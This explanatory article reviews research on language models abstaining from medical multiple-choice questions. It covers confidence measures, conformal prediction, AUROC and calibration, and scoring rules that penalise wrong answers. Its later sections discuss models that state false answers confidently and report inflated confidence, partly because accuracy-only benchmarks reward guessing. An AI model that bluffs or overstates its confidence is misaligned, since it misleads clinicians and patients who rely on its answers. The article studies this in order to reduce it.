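# Abstention as a test of language model reliability in medical question answering

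## Medical exam questions and the option not to answer

Abstention in language model research means declining to commit to an answer. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It will usually answer a medical question, whether or not it has a good basis for the answer. Several research groups have therefore added an option such as "I don't know" to medical exam questions and counted how often the model chooses it. They hope that a model that declines at the right moments can separate the questions it can answer reliably from those it can't, and that doctors and patients could then rely on it more.

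*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. The definition covers a range of behaviour, from saying "I don't know" to offering conflicting conclusions. Abstention is simpler on a multiple-choice exam, where the model picks either the abstention option or another one.

### How a model answers a multiple-choice question

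A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. For an exam question the tester supplies the question, the lettered options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, so that only the scores of the letters matter. If the letters A to D have scores a, b, c and d, the probability of A among the four is

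e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d).

The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and the other probabilities show how close the other options came. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Knowing When to Abstain*, getting the probabilities directly from open models and through OpenAI's programming interface for its GPT models. They had to exclude OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, from one comparison because OpenAI does not release probabilities for them.

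A tester can also take the answer from the model's written reply instead of its probabilities. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, had 17 models write replies and used a program to extract the chosen letter. They ran the models at a "temperature" of 0.7, which means each reply was drawn at random, with likelier letters favoured, and was not always the likeliest one. At this setting, a model that gives A a probability of 60% and B 40% will answer B slightly more than a third of the time.

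When a model has to reply at once, it has no separate step for checking its confidence and deciding whether to answer. An abstention option such as "E: I don't know" is one more answer choice, and it must score higher than A, B, C and D to be selected.

### The question sets

Four question sets recur in this research. The best known is MedQA, introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). Its 12,723 English questions come from real and mock papers for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and a typical question describes a patient's case in a paragraph and offers four options. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) introduced a much larger set of 193,155 questions, taken from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests. These questions are much shorter, averaging about 13 words.

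AMBOSS is a commercial question bank for medical students. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* (Gilson, Safranek and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has over 2,700 questions for Step 1 of the exam and 3,150 for Step 2. According to its *Question difficulty* page, AMBOSS grades each question from one to five based on how often its users answer it correctly, with five for the hardest 5%.

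JAMA Clinical Challenges are real cases from the journals of the American Medical Association, whose editors choose them because they are difficult and unusual. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,524 of these cases, each with four answer options. The average case is 371 tokens long, compared with 137 for a MedQA question. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 67% of the cases correctly, compared with 79% of the MedQA questions.

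### What accuracy leaves out

In one MedQA question that Jin and colleagues print, shortened here, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex with someone he met on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a urine culture grows nothing. The options for the cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia, which inflames the urinary tract and does not grow in a routine culture.

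If the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, a doctor who knows why the culture grew nothing gets the same mark as one who has no idea and picks A because it comes first.

Over a whole exam the luck evens out, but the guessing stays hidden in the total. Someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest will score about 70%, since a quarter of the remaining 40% come out right by chance. Someone who knows 70% of the answers and leaves the rest blank also scores 70%. Now give each of them a hundred patients with problems of the same kind. The guesser gets about 30 of them wrong, with nothing to mark those 30 out from the others. The second doctor gets none wrong and sends 30 on to a colleague. (Real guessing is seldom blind, because a half-remembered fact will often rule out an option or two, so the true gap is messier than this.)

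Models can also give the same answer with very different levels of confidence. Suppose one model gives chlamydia, option A, a probability of 97%, and another gives it 31% and each of the other three options 23%. Both answer A, so an accuracy score treats them as equal.

The explanation that accompanies an answer does not settle whether the answer is right. Gilson and colleagues gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT 189 free practice questions from the exam's publisher. It got 74 wrong, and every reply, right or wrong, included a logical justification, so a reader could not have found any of the errors by looking for a missing argument. The use of facts from outside the question was a weak clue: on questions for the first step of the exam, 93% of the right answers included such facts, compared with 48% of the wrong ones. That model is four years old, and its successors make fewer mistakes.

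### Four reasons for not answering

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values. For multiple-choice questions, it is useful to split the first group in two, because the problem can lie in the information given or in the answer options. The chlamydia case can illustrate each of the four resulting reasons.

The model may lack the knowledge to answer, like a doctor who never learned that chlamydia doesn't show up in a routine culture. To test for this, the researcher leaves the questions unchanged and checks whether the model abstains on those it would otherwise get wrong. No answer key lists which questions to skip, because a question that one model should skip may be easy for another.

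The question may lack information. Without the sexual history and the urine results, the example describes only a young man with pain on urinating, which has many causes. When information is missing, the right response is in principle the same for every model and every doctor, and a tester can produce such questions by deleting facts. But somebody has to judge whether too little is left, and the options can still reveal the answer. Of the four offered here, chlamydia would remain the best choice even without those facts.

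A question may also have no correct option. For example, a tester can deliberately remove the correct answer, chlamydia, and leave only lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The tester then knows for certain that the model should not choose any of them. But a doctor who recognises the case will reject all three with full confidence, so "none of the above" is a claim about the patient here and is closer to a correct answer than to an admission of ignorance.

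Lastly, a policy may forbid an answer. A company might instruct its chatbot never to name a diagnosis to a member of the public, and a model under that rule would refuse the question even if the probability of chlamydia were 97%. *When silence is safer*, a review of abstention in healthcare, also distinguishes abstaining out of uncertainty from abstaining for safety. Only the other three reasons relate to reliability, because a count of policy refusals measures how well a model follows its rules.

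Wen and colleagues also express their scheme in symbols, which show how the first reason differs from the next two. They use a(x) for how answerable a query x is, c(x, y) for the model's confidence in a reply y, and h for how well the query and reply fit human values. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The system abstains outright if any of them is 0 and answers outright if all of them are 1. For other values, the designer chooses a rule for combining them. Answerability depends only on the query, which in an exam question includes the options, while confidence also depends on the model and its reply. One answer key can therefore serve all models when a test makes the question unanswerable, but not when it tests for missing knowledge.

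Unmodified exam questions should give a model only one reason to abstain, which is that it doesn't know the answer. Jin and colleagues define the task as choosing the single most appropriate option, and Pal and colleagues excluded questions that had no best answer or that depended on a picture or a table. This is sensible for an exam but awkward for a test of abstention, because a perfect candidate would never abstain. Doctors can't be sure that the information they have is enough for a diagnosis. Guo and colleagues mention that physicians withhold a diagnosis when there is too little clinical signal or when the presentation is unfamiliar, and excluding unanswerable questions from an exam removes the first of these reasons.

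*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives every question in its general-knowledge test a single option that reads "I Don't Know/None of the above". A model can choose this option either because it has ruled out the others or because it cannot determine the answer, and its choice does not show which.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model from IBM's Granite family that was trained to abstain. When given a MedMCQA question about what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, the model chose "I Don't Know" on the ground that the question lacked context. The answer key lists a correct option, that the outer circle is darker than the inner square, but the paper counts the reply as a correct abstention on an underspecified question. That judgement has some merit, because the monitor is a heat-sensitive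 label whose colours distinguish a usable vial from a spoiled one, and the question doesn't ask about either. However, the reason the model gave is vague enough to fit almost any question, and a model that had never learned what the label is could as easily have given it.

### From abstention to reliability

The case for treating abstention as evidence of reliability has three steps:

1. The model has an internal uncertainty, some quantity that is higher for some questions than for others and that a tester can measure.
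2. The model's abstentions reflect that uncertainty, so that it abstains more often where the uncertainty is higher.
3. The uncertainty reflects the model's risk of error, so that it is wrong more often where the uncertainty is higher.

If all three hold, the model abstains where mistakes are likely, and the remaining answers are safer than the full set would have been. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*. They measure uncertainty by conformal prediction, a method that turns the model's probabilities into a set of options likely to contain the right one. In their early results, higher uncertainty is associated with more abstention and lower accuracy, and they describe abstention as "a practical handle for probing model reliability".

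Each step can fail while the other two hold. The first fails if the measured quantity changes with things unrelated to medicine, such as the order of the options, or if two ways of measuring it disagree about which questions are uncertain. The second fails if the model with 31% on chlamydia still answers A because "I don't know" scored even lower. It also fails if a phrase in the question triggers abstention regardless of the probabilities. The third fails when a model has learned an outdated treatment from thousands of pages of text. Such a model may give the old drug a probability of 97%, and it will then choose the wrong drug even if the first two steps hold.

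Some of these failures are worse than others. If only the second step fails, an engineer can ignore the model's own abstentions and withhold every answer whose probability falls below a chosen level. This repair does not work for the third, because the probabilities used to filter the answers are themselves misleading. The abstention rate alone does not distinguish between these situations. If a model abstained on every tenth question regardless of content, its rate would be 10%, but its abstentions would give no information about its errors.

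### Where the idea came from

The idea of letting a model abstain is older than language models. In classical pattern recognition, a classifier with a "reject option" hands a case to a human when no category is probable enough. Its designers set the cut-off by weighing the harm of a mistake against the human's time. In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang applied this idea to question answering, with systems that answer selectively when the questions differ from those in training. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can sometimes predict whether their own answers are correct, if the question is in the right format. General benchmarks followed, including one from Madhusudhan and colleagues in 2024 with 2,900 questions, half of them unanswerable, and AbstentionBench in 2025.

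The medical tests followed soon after. Machcha and colleagues presented preliminary experiments at a workshop in November 2025 and published their full benchmark, MedAbstain, in January 2026. Guo and colleagues published CLEAR in May. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) presents MedQAbstain, a benchmark that deletes the correct answer and offers "I abstain" as a choice with clinical consequences. Other groups have worked on systems that decide when a medical model should abstain, for instance by consulting a graph of medical knowledge or asking the patient another question. *Unanimously Wrong* (October 2026) argues that these systems either need resources beyond the model's ordinary setup or rely on a score whose cut-off gives no guarantee about errors.

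## Measuring a model's uncertainty

Testing whether a model abstains when it is uncertain requires a way to measure its uncertainty. Researchers mostly use four methods: reading off the probabilities of the answer options, asking the model how confident it is, repeating the same question many times to see how often the answer changes, and building a conformal prediction set. These methods can give conflicting results for the same answer.

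*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) works through one such case. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis. The tokens of that answer have an average probability of 76%. When the model answers the same message 15 times, it gives appendicitis 10 times, or 67%. When asked to analyse the case and rate its own confidence, it replies 60. A clinic that showed patients only answers with at least 70% confidence would show this one under the first measure and withhold it under the other two.

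Researchers judge a confidence measure by its discrimination and its calibration. A measure discriminates well if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually report this as the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A measure is well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. To check this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.

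A confidence measure can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. Discrimination matters more for abstention, because a tester can compensate for inflated confidence by raising the threshold for accepting an answer.

### Option probabilities

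On a multiple-choice question, researchers can convert the model's score for each letter into a probability and use the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Some instead measure uncertainty by the entropy of all the option probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options share it equally. Both methods take little compute because the model has to reply only once.

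Uncertainty is harder to measure when an answer is several tokens long. In the appendicitis case, the model wrote three tokens: "append" with a probability of 32%, "icit" with 97% and "is" with 99.99%. Very few continuations are plausible after "append", so the second and third tokens carry almost no information about the diagnosis. The average of 76% therefore mostly reflects how predictable the rest of the word is once it has been started. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 31%, the model's probability for the whole word.

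The probability of an answer also depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on general question sets with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept each answer fixed and measured its probability in different contexts. The average was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence rating. The ranking of the answers changed as well, and the AUROC of token probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Confidence stated in words had an AUROC of 0.70 on the same answers, so it did better than token probability measured after the bare question but worse than token probability measured after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Comparisons between measures are therefore incomplete unless they specify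 the prompt.

This measure isn't available for many closed models. Machcha and colleagues could not use it on OpenAI's reasoning models, and *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) left out Claude and Gemini because neither gave access to probabilities when the models were chosen in 2024. Even when probabilities are available, they can hide a reasoning model's uncertainty. Once the model has written an argument ending in "so the answer must be C", it will give the letter C a probability close to 1, however uncertain the earlier reasoning was.

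### Confidence stated in words

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for an answer letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Other researchers first ask the model for an answer, then send that answer back and ask the model to rate it. Both approaches produce a number that any user can read, and both work on every chatbot.

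A model produces its stated confidence in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces it to match the probabilities behind the answer. In Bentegeac and colleagues' tests, the stated numbers were nearly always above 80 and came in multiples of five. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which three models looked for wrist fractures in children's X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's numbers varied more, but averaged 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

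Kim and Kang also supplied answers themselves and had the models write only their confidence in them. The ratings barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. They also changed when a correct answer was written differently but had the same meaning.

### Agreement between repeated samples

A third method treats the model as a black box and measures how much its answers vary. The tester asks the same question perhaps 10 or 20 times, at a temperature above zero so that the replies can differ. The confidence is the share of replies that give the most common answer.

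Semantic entropy is a refinement for free-text answers. It groups replies that mean the same thing, then computes the entropy of the groups. In the appendicitis case, the other five replies were acute gastroenteritis (three times) and viral gastroenteritis (twice). With three separate groups, the entropy is 0.86, using natural logarithms. But viral gastroenteritis is usually an acute illness, and if those five replies count as one diagnosis, the entropy drops to 0.64. In practice, another language model often does the grouping.

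Replies to multiple-choice exam questions are easy to group by the option chosen. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, computed semantic entropy this way from 10 replies per question. They shuffled the options each time, so a model that tended to pick the letter B, whatever the answer beside it, would choose different answers and correctly be measured as uncertain.

Sampling works without access to probabilities, so it is the main option for closed models, but it requires generating 10 or 20 answers instead of one. The result also depends on the temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, so the replies agree more often than the underlying probabilities would suggest. This may partly explain why "append" began two thirds of the replies in the appendicitis case, where its probability was 32% and the temperature was 0.5.

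The more serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners has symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. The best models of late 2024, including o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got about half of the questions right, compared with 66% for five physicians. Over 15 runs per question, the models gave consistent answers far more often than correct ones. Repeating a question shows only whether a model's answers vary, so it doesn't detect an error the model makes every time because it has learned the wrong association.

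### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction corrects one of the other measures, usually the option probabilities, using questions with known answers. It returns a set of options instead of a number, and a larger set means more uncertainty. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, liken the set to a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could plausibly explain a patient's symptoms.

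The tester begins by choosing an error rate α. With α = 0.1, the sets should contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This is the target that Machcha and colleagues chose for MedAbstain, following the procedure of Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose the exam has 1,000 questions. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Set aside some of the questions at random as a calibration set. Machcha and colleagues used 30%, which would be 300 questions here.
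2. For each calibration question, compute a score for the correct option. A high score means that the model's probabilities fit the correct answer badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration questions and the brackets mean rounding up. With 300 questions, 301 × 0.9 is 270.9, so the 271st smallest score becomes the threshold.
4. For each of the remaining 700 questions, compute the score of every option and keep the options that score no higher than the threshold.

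The method works with any score. MedAbstain uses two, LAC and APS. The LAC score of an option is one minus its probability. The APS score, which comes from *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020), is the option's probability plus the probabilities of all more likely options.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 to a question's four options, and calibration has produced a threshold of 0.88 for LAC and 0.90 for APS.

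| Option | Probability | LAC score | Kept (threshold 0.88) | APS score | Kept (threshold 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes | 0.55 | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes | 0.80 | yes |
| C | 0.15 | 0.85 | yes | 0.95 | no |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | no | 1.00 | no |

LAC keeps three options and APS keeps two, although the model and its probabilities are the same. Over a whole exam, however, LAC usually produces the smallest sets on average. Those sets tend to miss the correct answer too often on hard questions and too rarely on easy ones. APS evens out these error rates but produces larger sets. A set size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score produced it. Ye and colleagues averaged the results from the two scores.

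#### Empty sets

The plain APS rule can produce an empty set when a model is very confident, which is odd. If option A has a probability of 0.97, its APS score is also 0.97. That is above the threshold of 0.90, and every other option scores higher still, so all the options are excluded.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) avoids this by also including the option that takes the running total past the threshold. The confident model then gets a set containing only A. The same change adds option C to the set in the table, so APS would keep three options instead of two. The paper's sample code still uses the plain rule, so anyone who copies it can get empty sets.

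*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) also adds the extra option, but includes an optional random step that sometimes removes it. This step brings the sets' coverage closer to exactly 90%. At a threshold of 0.90, option C in the table would stay in two runs out of three, and the option with 0.97 would drop out in about 7% of runs. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) advises against random sets in most practical situations, since patients would not want their diagnoses to depend on a random number.

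LAC can also return an empty set, but for the opposite reason. A very accurate model may have a LAC threshold as low as 0.40, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.60 to be included. In the example no option reaches that, so the set is empty because the model is uncertain. If a tester averages set sizes and counts this question as zero, one of the model's least certain answers will look like one of its most certain. Machcha and colleagues describe a set of one as the highest confidence, though the rule they give permits empty sets.

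#### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is popular because it comes with a mathematical guarantee, and the reason it holds is simple. Take the 300 calibration scores and add the score of the correct option on one new question. If nothing sets the new question apart from the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 301 places from lowest to highest. The chance that it lands in the first 271 is 271/301, or just over 90%, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct answer. In symbols,

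P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

This is called the coverage guarantee. Coverage here does not mean the share of questions that a model answers. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, even if its probabilities are meaningless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that scores made of random noise would still give valid sets, which would be random but large enough to contain the answer 90% of the time. So reaching 90% is no evidence that a model's scores reflect its uncertainty. For that, the sets have to be larger on the questions the model gets wrong. Kumar and colleagues found this with LLaMA-13B, an open model from 2023, whose accuracy fell as set size grew in all 16 subjects they tested.

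The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B meet the 90% target exactly. In a hospital, group B could be the patients with rare diseases. A doctor therefore can't conclude that one patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the diagnosis. No method can guarantee this for every individual case without further assumptions.

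The stated rate is also an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky draw of calibration questions gives a threshold that is slightly too low for the whole exam. With 1,000 calibration questions, the true rate usually falls between 88% and 92%. With 300, the range is roughly 87% to 93%.

All of this assumes that calibration and test questions are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines data as exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same when their order is shuffled. A random split of one exam meets this condition, but calibrating on one exam and testing on another may not. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, the sets contained the correct answer only about 83% of the time. The drop was smaller between related subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. Calibrating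 on intact questions and testing on deliberately altered ones also breaks the assumption.

#### Closed models and very accurate ones

If a company hides its model's probabilities, a tester can build conformal sets from repeated samples. Testoni and Calixto drew 20 answers per question and used each option's share of them as its probability. If 17 of the 20 answers pick the correct option, its score is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. They tested three open models in six common specialties, with a coverage target of 90%. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with an average of 1.18 options per set, and the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1% with 1.40. Llama-3.1-70B missed the target at 85.5%, with 1.08.

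Testoni and Calixto attribute the shortfall to overconfidence and to poor generalisation from the calibration questions to the test questions. The second explanation is more convincing. When an overconfident model is wrong during calibration, the correct answer gets a bad score, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets, so overconfidence alone should leave the guarantee intact. Sampling is also a limitation, because an option that never appears in the samples can enter the set only if the threshold is high enough to admit every option. On almost 5% of the questions, none of Llama's 20 answers was correct.

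Set size may reveal little about a very accurate model's uncertainty. If the model's first choice is right on 91% of questions, sets with one option already meet a 90% target. A tester can raise the target to 99%, but then needs at least 99 calibration questions to get any threshold, and far more to get a stable one.

### Which measures separate right answers from wrong ones

In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models, on about 2,500 MedQA questions (2,522 in their text and 2,487 in their figures). Token probability discriminated better in every model. These are the AUROCs for five of them:

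| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

For the weaker models, stated confidence was close to a coin toss. Both measures improved as the models became more accurate.

To illustrate an AUROC of 0.87, suppose we gave 1,000 questions to GPT-4o, which answered 89% correctly. Above the cut-off that Bentegeac and colleagues found best, there would be about 703 right answers and only 14 wrong ones. The 283 answers below it would include the other 96 mistakes and 187 right answers. Real performance would probably be a little worse, because they chose the cut-off on the same questions they used to evaluate it. The probabilities are so tightly clustered near the top that the cut-off rounds to 100%, and even an answer shown as "97% confident"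 would fall below it.

Token probability also came out ahead on exam questions from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China. But it discriminated less well on the mainland Chinese questions in the smaller models, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b.

Testoni and Calixto's findings seem at first to contradict these results. They tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties, and token probability did poorly. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.66 on the common specialties, compared with 0.84 for semantic entropy. For the reasoning model s1.1-32B, the figures were 0.74 and 0.86. Semantic entropy was the strongest measure overall.

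This is probably because the two studies used different token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single letter, while Testoni and Calixto averaged over a written answer, where most words have little to do with the choice between A and B. Bentegeac and colleagues saw the same effect with perplexity, which uses every token in the reply. For Llama 3.1-70b, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77. So the letter's probability is a good measure when it is available and the model answers directly, but sampling is better for longer answers.

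For reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto also found a substitute for sampling that takes less computation. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the model's reasoning, and fitted a simple formula that predicts from these counts whether the answer is right. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.79 from a single reply. The method requires visible reasoning, which rules out many closed models.

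The results vary considerably by specialty. With semantic entropy, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. In clinical laboratory science it was only 0.71, even though the model answered 93% of those questions correctly. These differences rest on few mistakes. GPT-4.1 got about six of the 106 clinical psychology questions wrong, so one or two different errors could have changed its AUROC noticeably. A firmer finding is that more accurate models don't necessarily have better discrimination. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest open model and one of the least accurate, had the best AUROC of all, while its calibration was among the worst.

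Tests on newer models have mostly relied on stated confidence, which needs no access to probabilities. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. GPT-5 answered 91.1% correctly with a calibration error of 0.063, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 88.6% correctly with an error of 0.060. Gemini 2.5 answered 90.4% correctly but was overconfident, with an error of 0.094. GPT-4o had the largest error, 0.127. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for questions about the skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, though with 100 questions per specialty, chance accounts for some of that spread.

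This is a clear improvement on GPT-3.5, whose typical stated confidence was 100 while it got four questions in ten wrong. But Boie and colleagues report calibration and no AUROC, and a model with 91% accuracy can get a low calibration error by giving 90 as its confidence most of the time. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* (2026) offers some evidence on discrimination, from real patients with hip impingement. GPT-5's stated confidence correlated strongly with the accuracy of its treatment decisions. Grok-4's correlated only weakly, DeepSeek-R1's was sometimes high for wrong decisions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed in the middle of the scale even for correct ones.

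## Scoring abstentions and setting the threshold for answering

Even when a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, whether it should answer at 80% confidence depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A scoring rule quantifies that difference.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

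p − (1 − p)c.

Answering is worthwhile only when this is above zero, which means

p > c/(1 + c).

The table applies the rule to the two models from the chlamydia example, one with 97% confidence in its answer and the other with 31%, assuming both figures are accurate.

| Penalty c | Threshold for answering | Average score at 97% | Average score at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.85 | −2.45 |
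| 9 | 90% | 0.70 | −5.90 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is ordinary accuracy, and abstaining is never the better choice. Even a model with little confidence gains by answering, and blind guessing among four options earns 0.25 points on average. A penalty of a third of a point would raise the threshold for answering to 25%. Blind guessing would then earn nothing on average, but a model would still gain by answering whenever partial knowledge raised its chance of being right above 25%.

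Abstaining also has a downside in a clinic, because the patient has to wait and somebody else has to see them. If a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention loses d, the threshold for answering drops to (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and d = 0.5, the threshold is 70% instead of 80%. If delay does as much harm as a mistake, d equals c and the model should always answer.

The rule only works if the confidence is accurate. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. With a penalty of 9, it will give all of these answers and lose an average of 2 points on each.

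### The argument that accuracy scoring teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame accuracy scoring for much of the false information that models state confidently, known as hallucination. They start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce a large body of text. The model can't work out some facts, such as birthdays, because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

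Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" to such questions. But developers compare their models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks score an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an abstention might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might score 5 or 6. Developers who keep the best-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

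OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Accuracy puts the older model slightly ahead. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and its successor −4. (A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0 and beat both.)

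Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty to existing benchmarks and stating it in each question. For example, testers might instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Testers can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 0.75 points for an abstention and none for an error.

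They tested this idea in a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Four models answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered twice and then judged whether its two replies agreed, and it abstained if they did not. These are the average scores when the question did not mention the scoring:

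| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 1 with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models but raised their scores under a rule that deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for every model.

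Stating the scoring in the question also helped. Without the safeguard, GPT-5's score at c = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered far too often and averaged below zero even with the scoring stated, so hidden scoring can't be the only problem.

#### Replies to the argument

If abstaining always earns zero and an answer might earn one point, a test-taker who wants the highest score should answer. It is less certain that this explains how models behave, because the incentive can affect a model only through the people who train it and choose between versions. Those people can resist the incentive. In OpenAI's own example, the company released a model with slightly lower accuracy than its predecessor but a third as many errors.

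More direct evidence that rewards matter during training comes from *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, in which moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But rewards come from human raters as well as benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that these raters, whose preferences guide much of later training, often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Changing how benchmarks score abstentions would not change that preference.

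*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument about scoring but expects better scoring to fix only part of the problem, and it leaves the rest to training for honesty. It also notes that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess has a reasonable chance of being right. When the model has to write its own answer, guessing helps the score only if the model has some idea of the answer.

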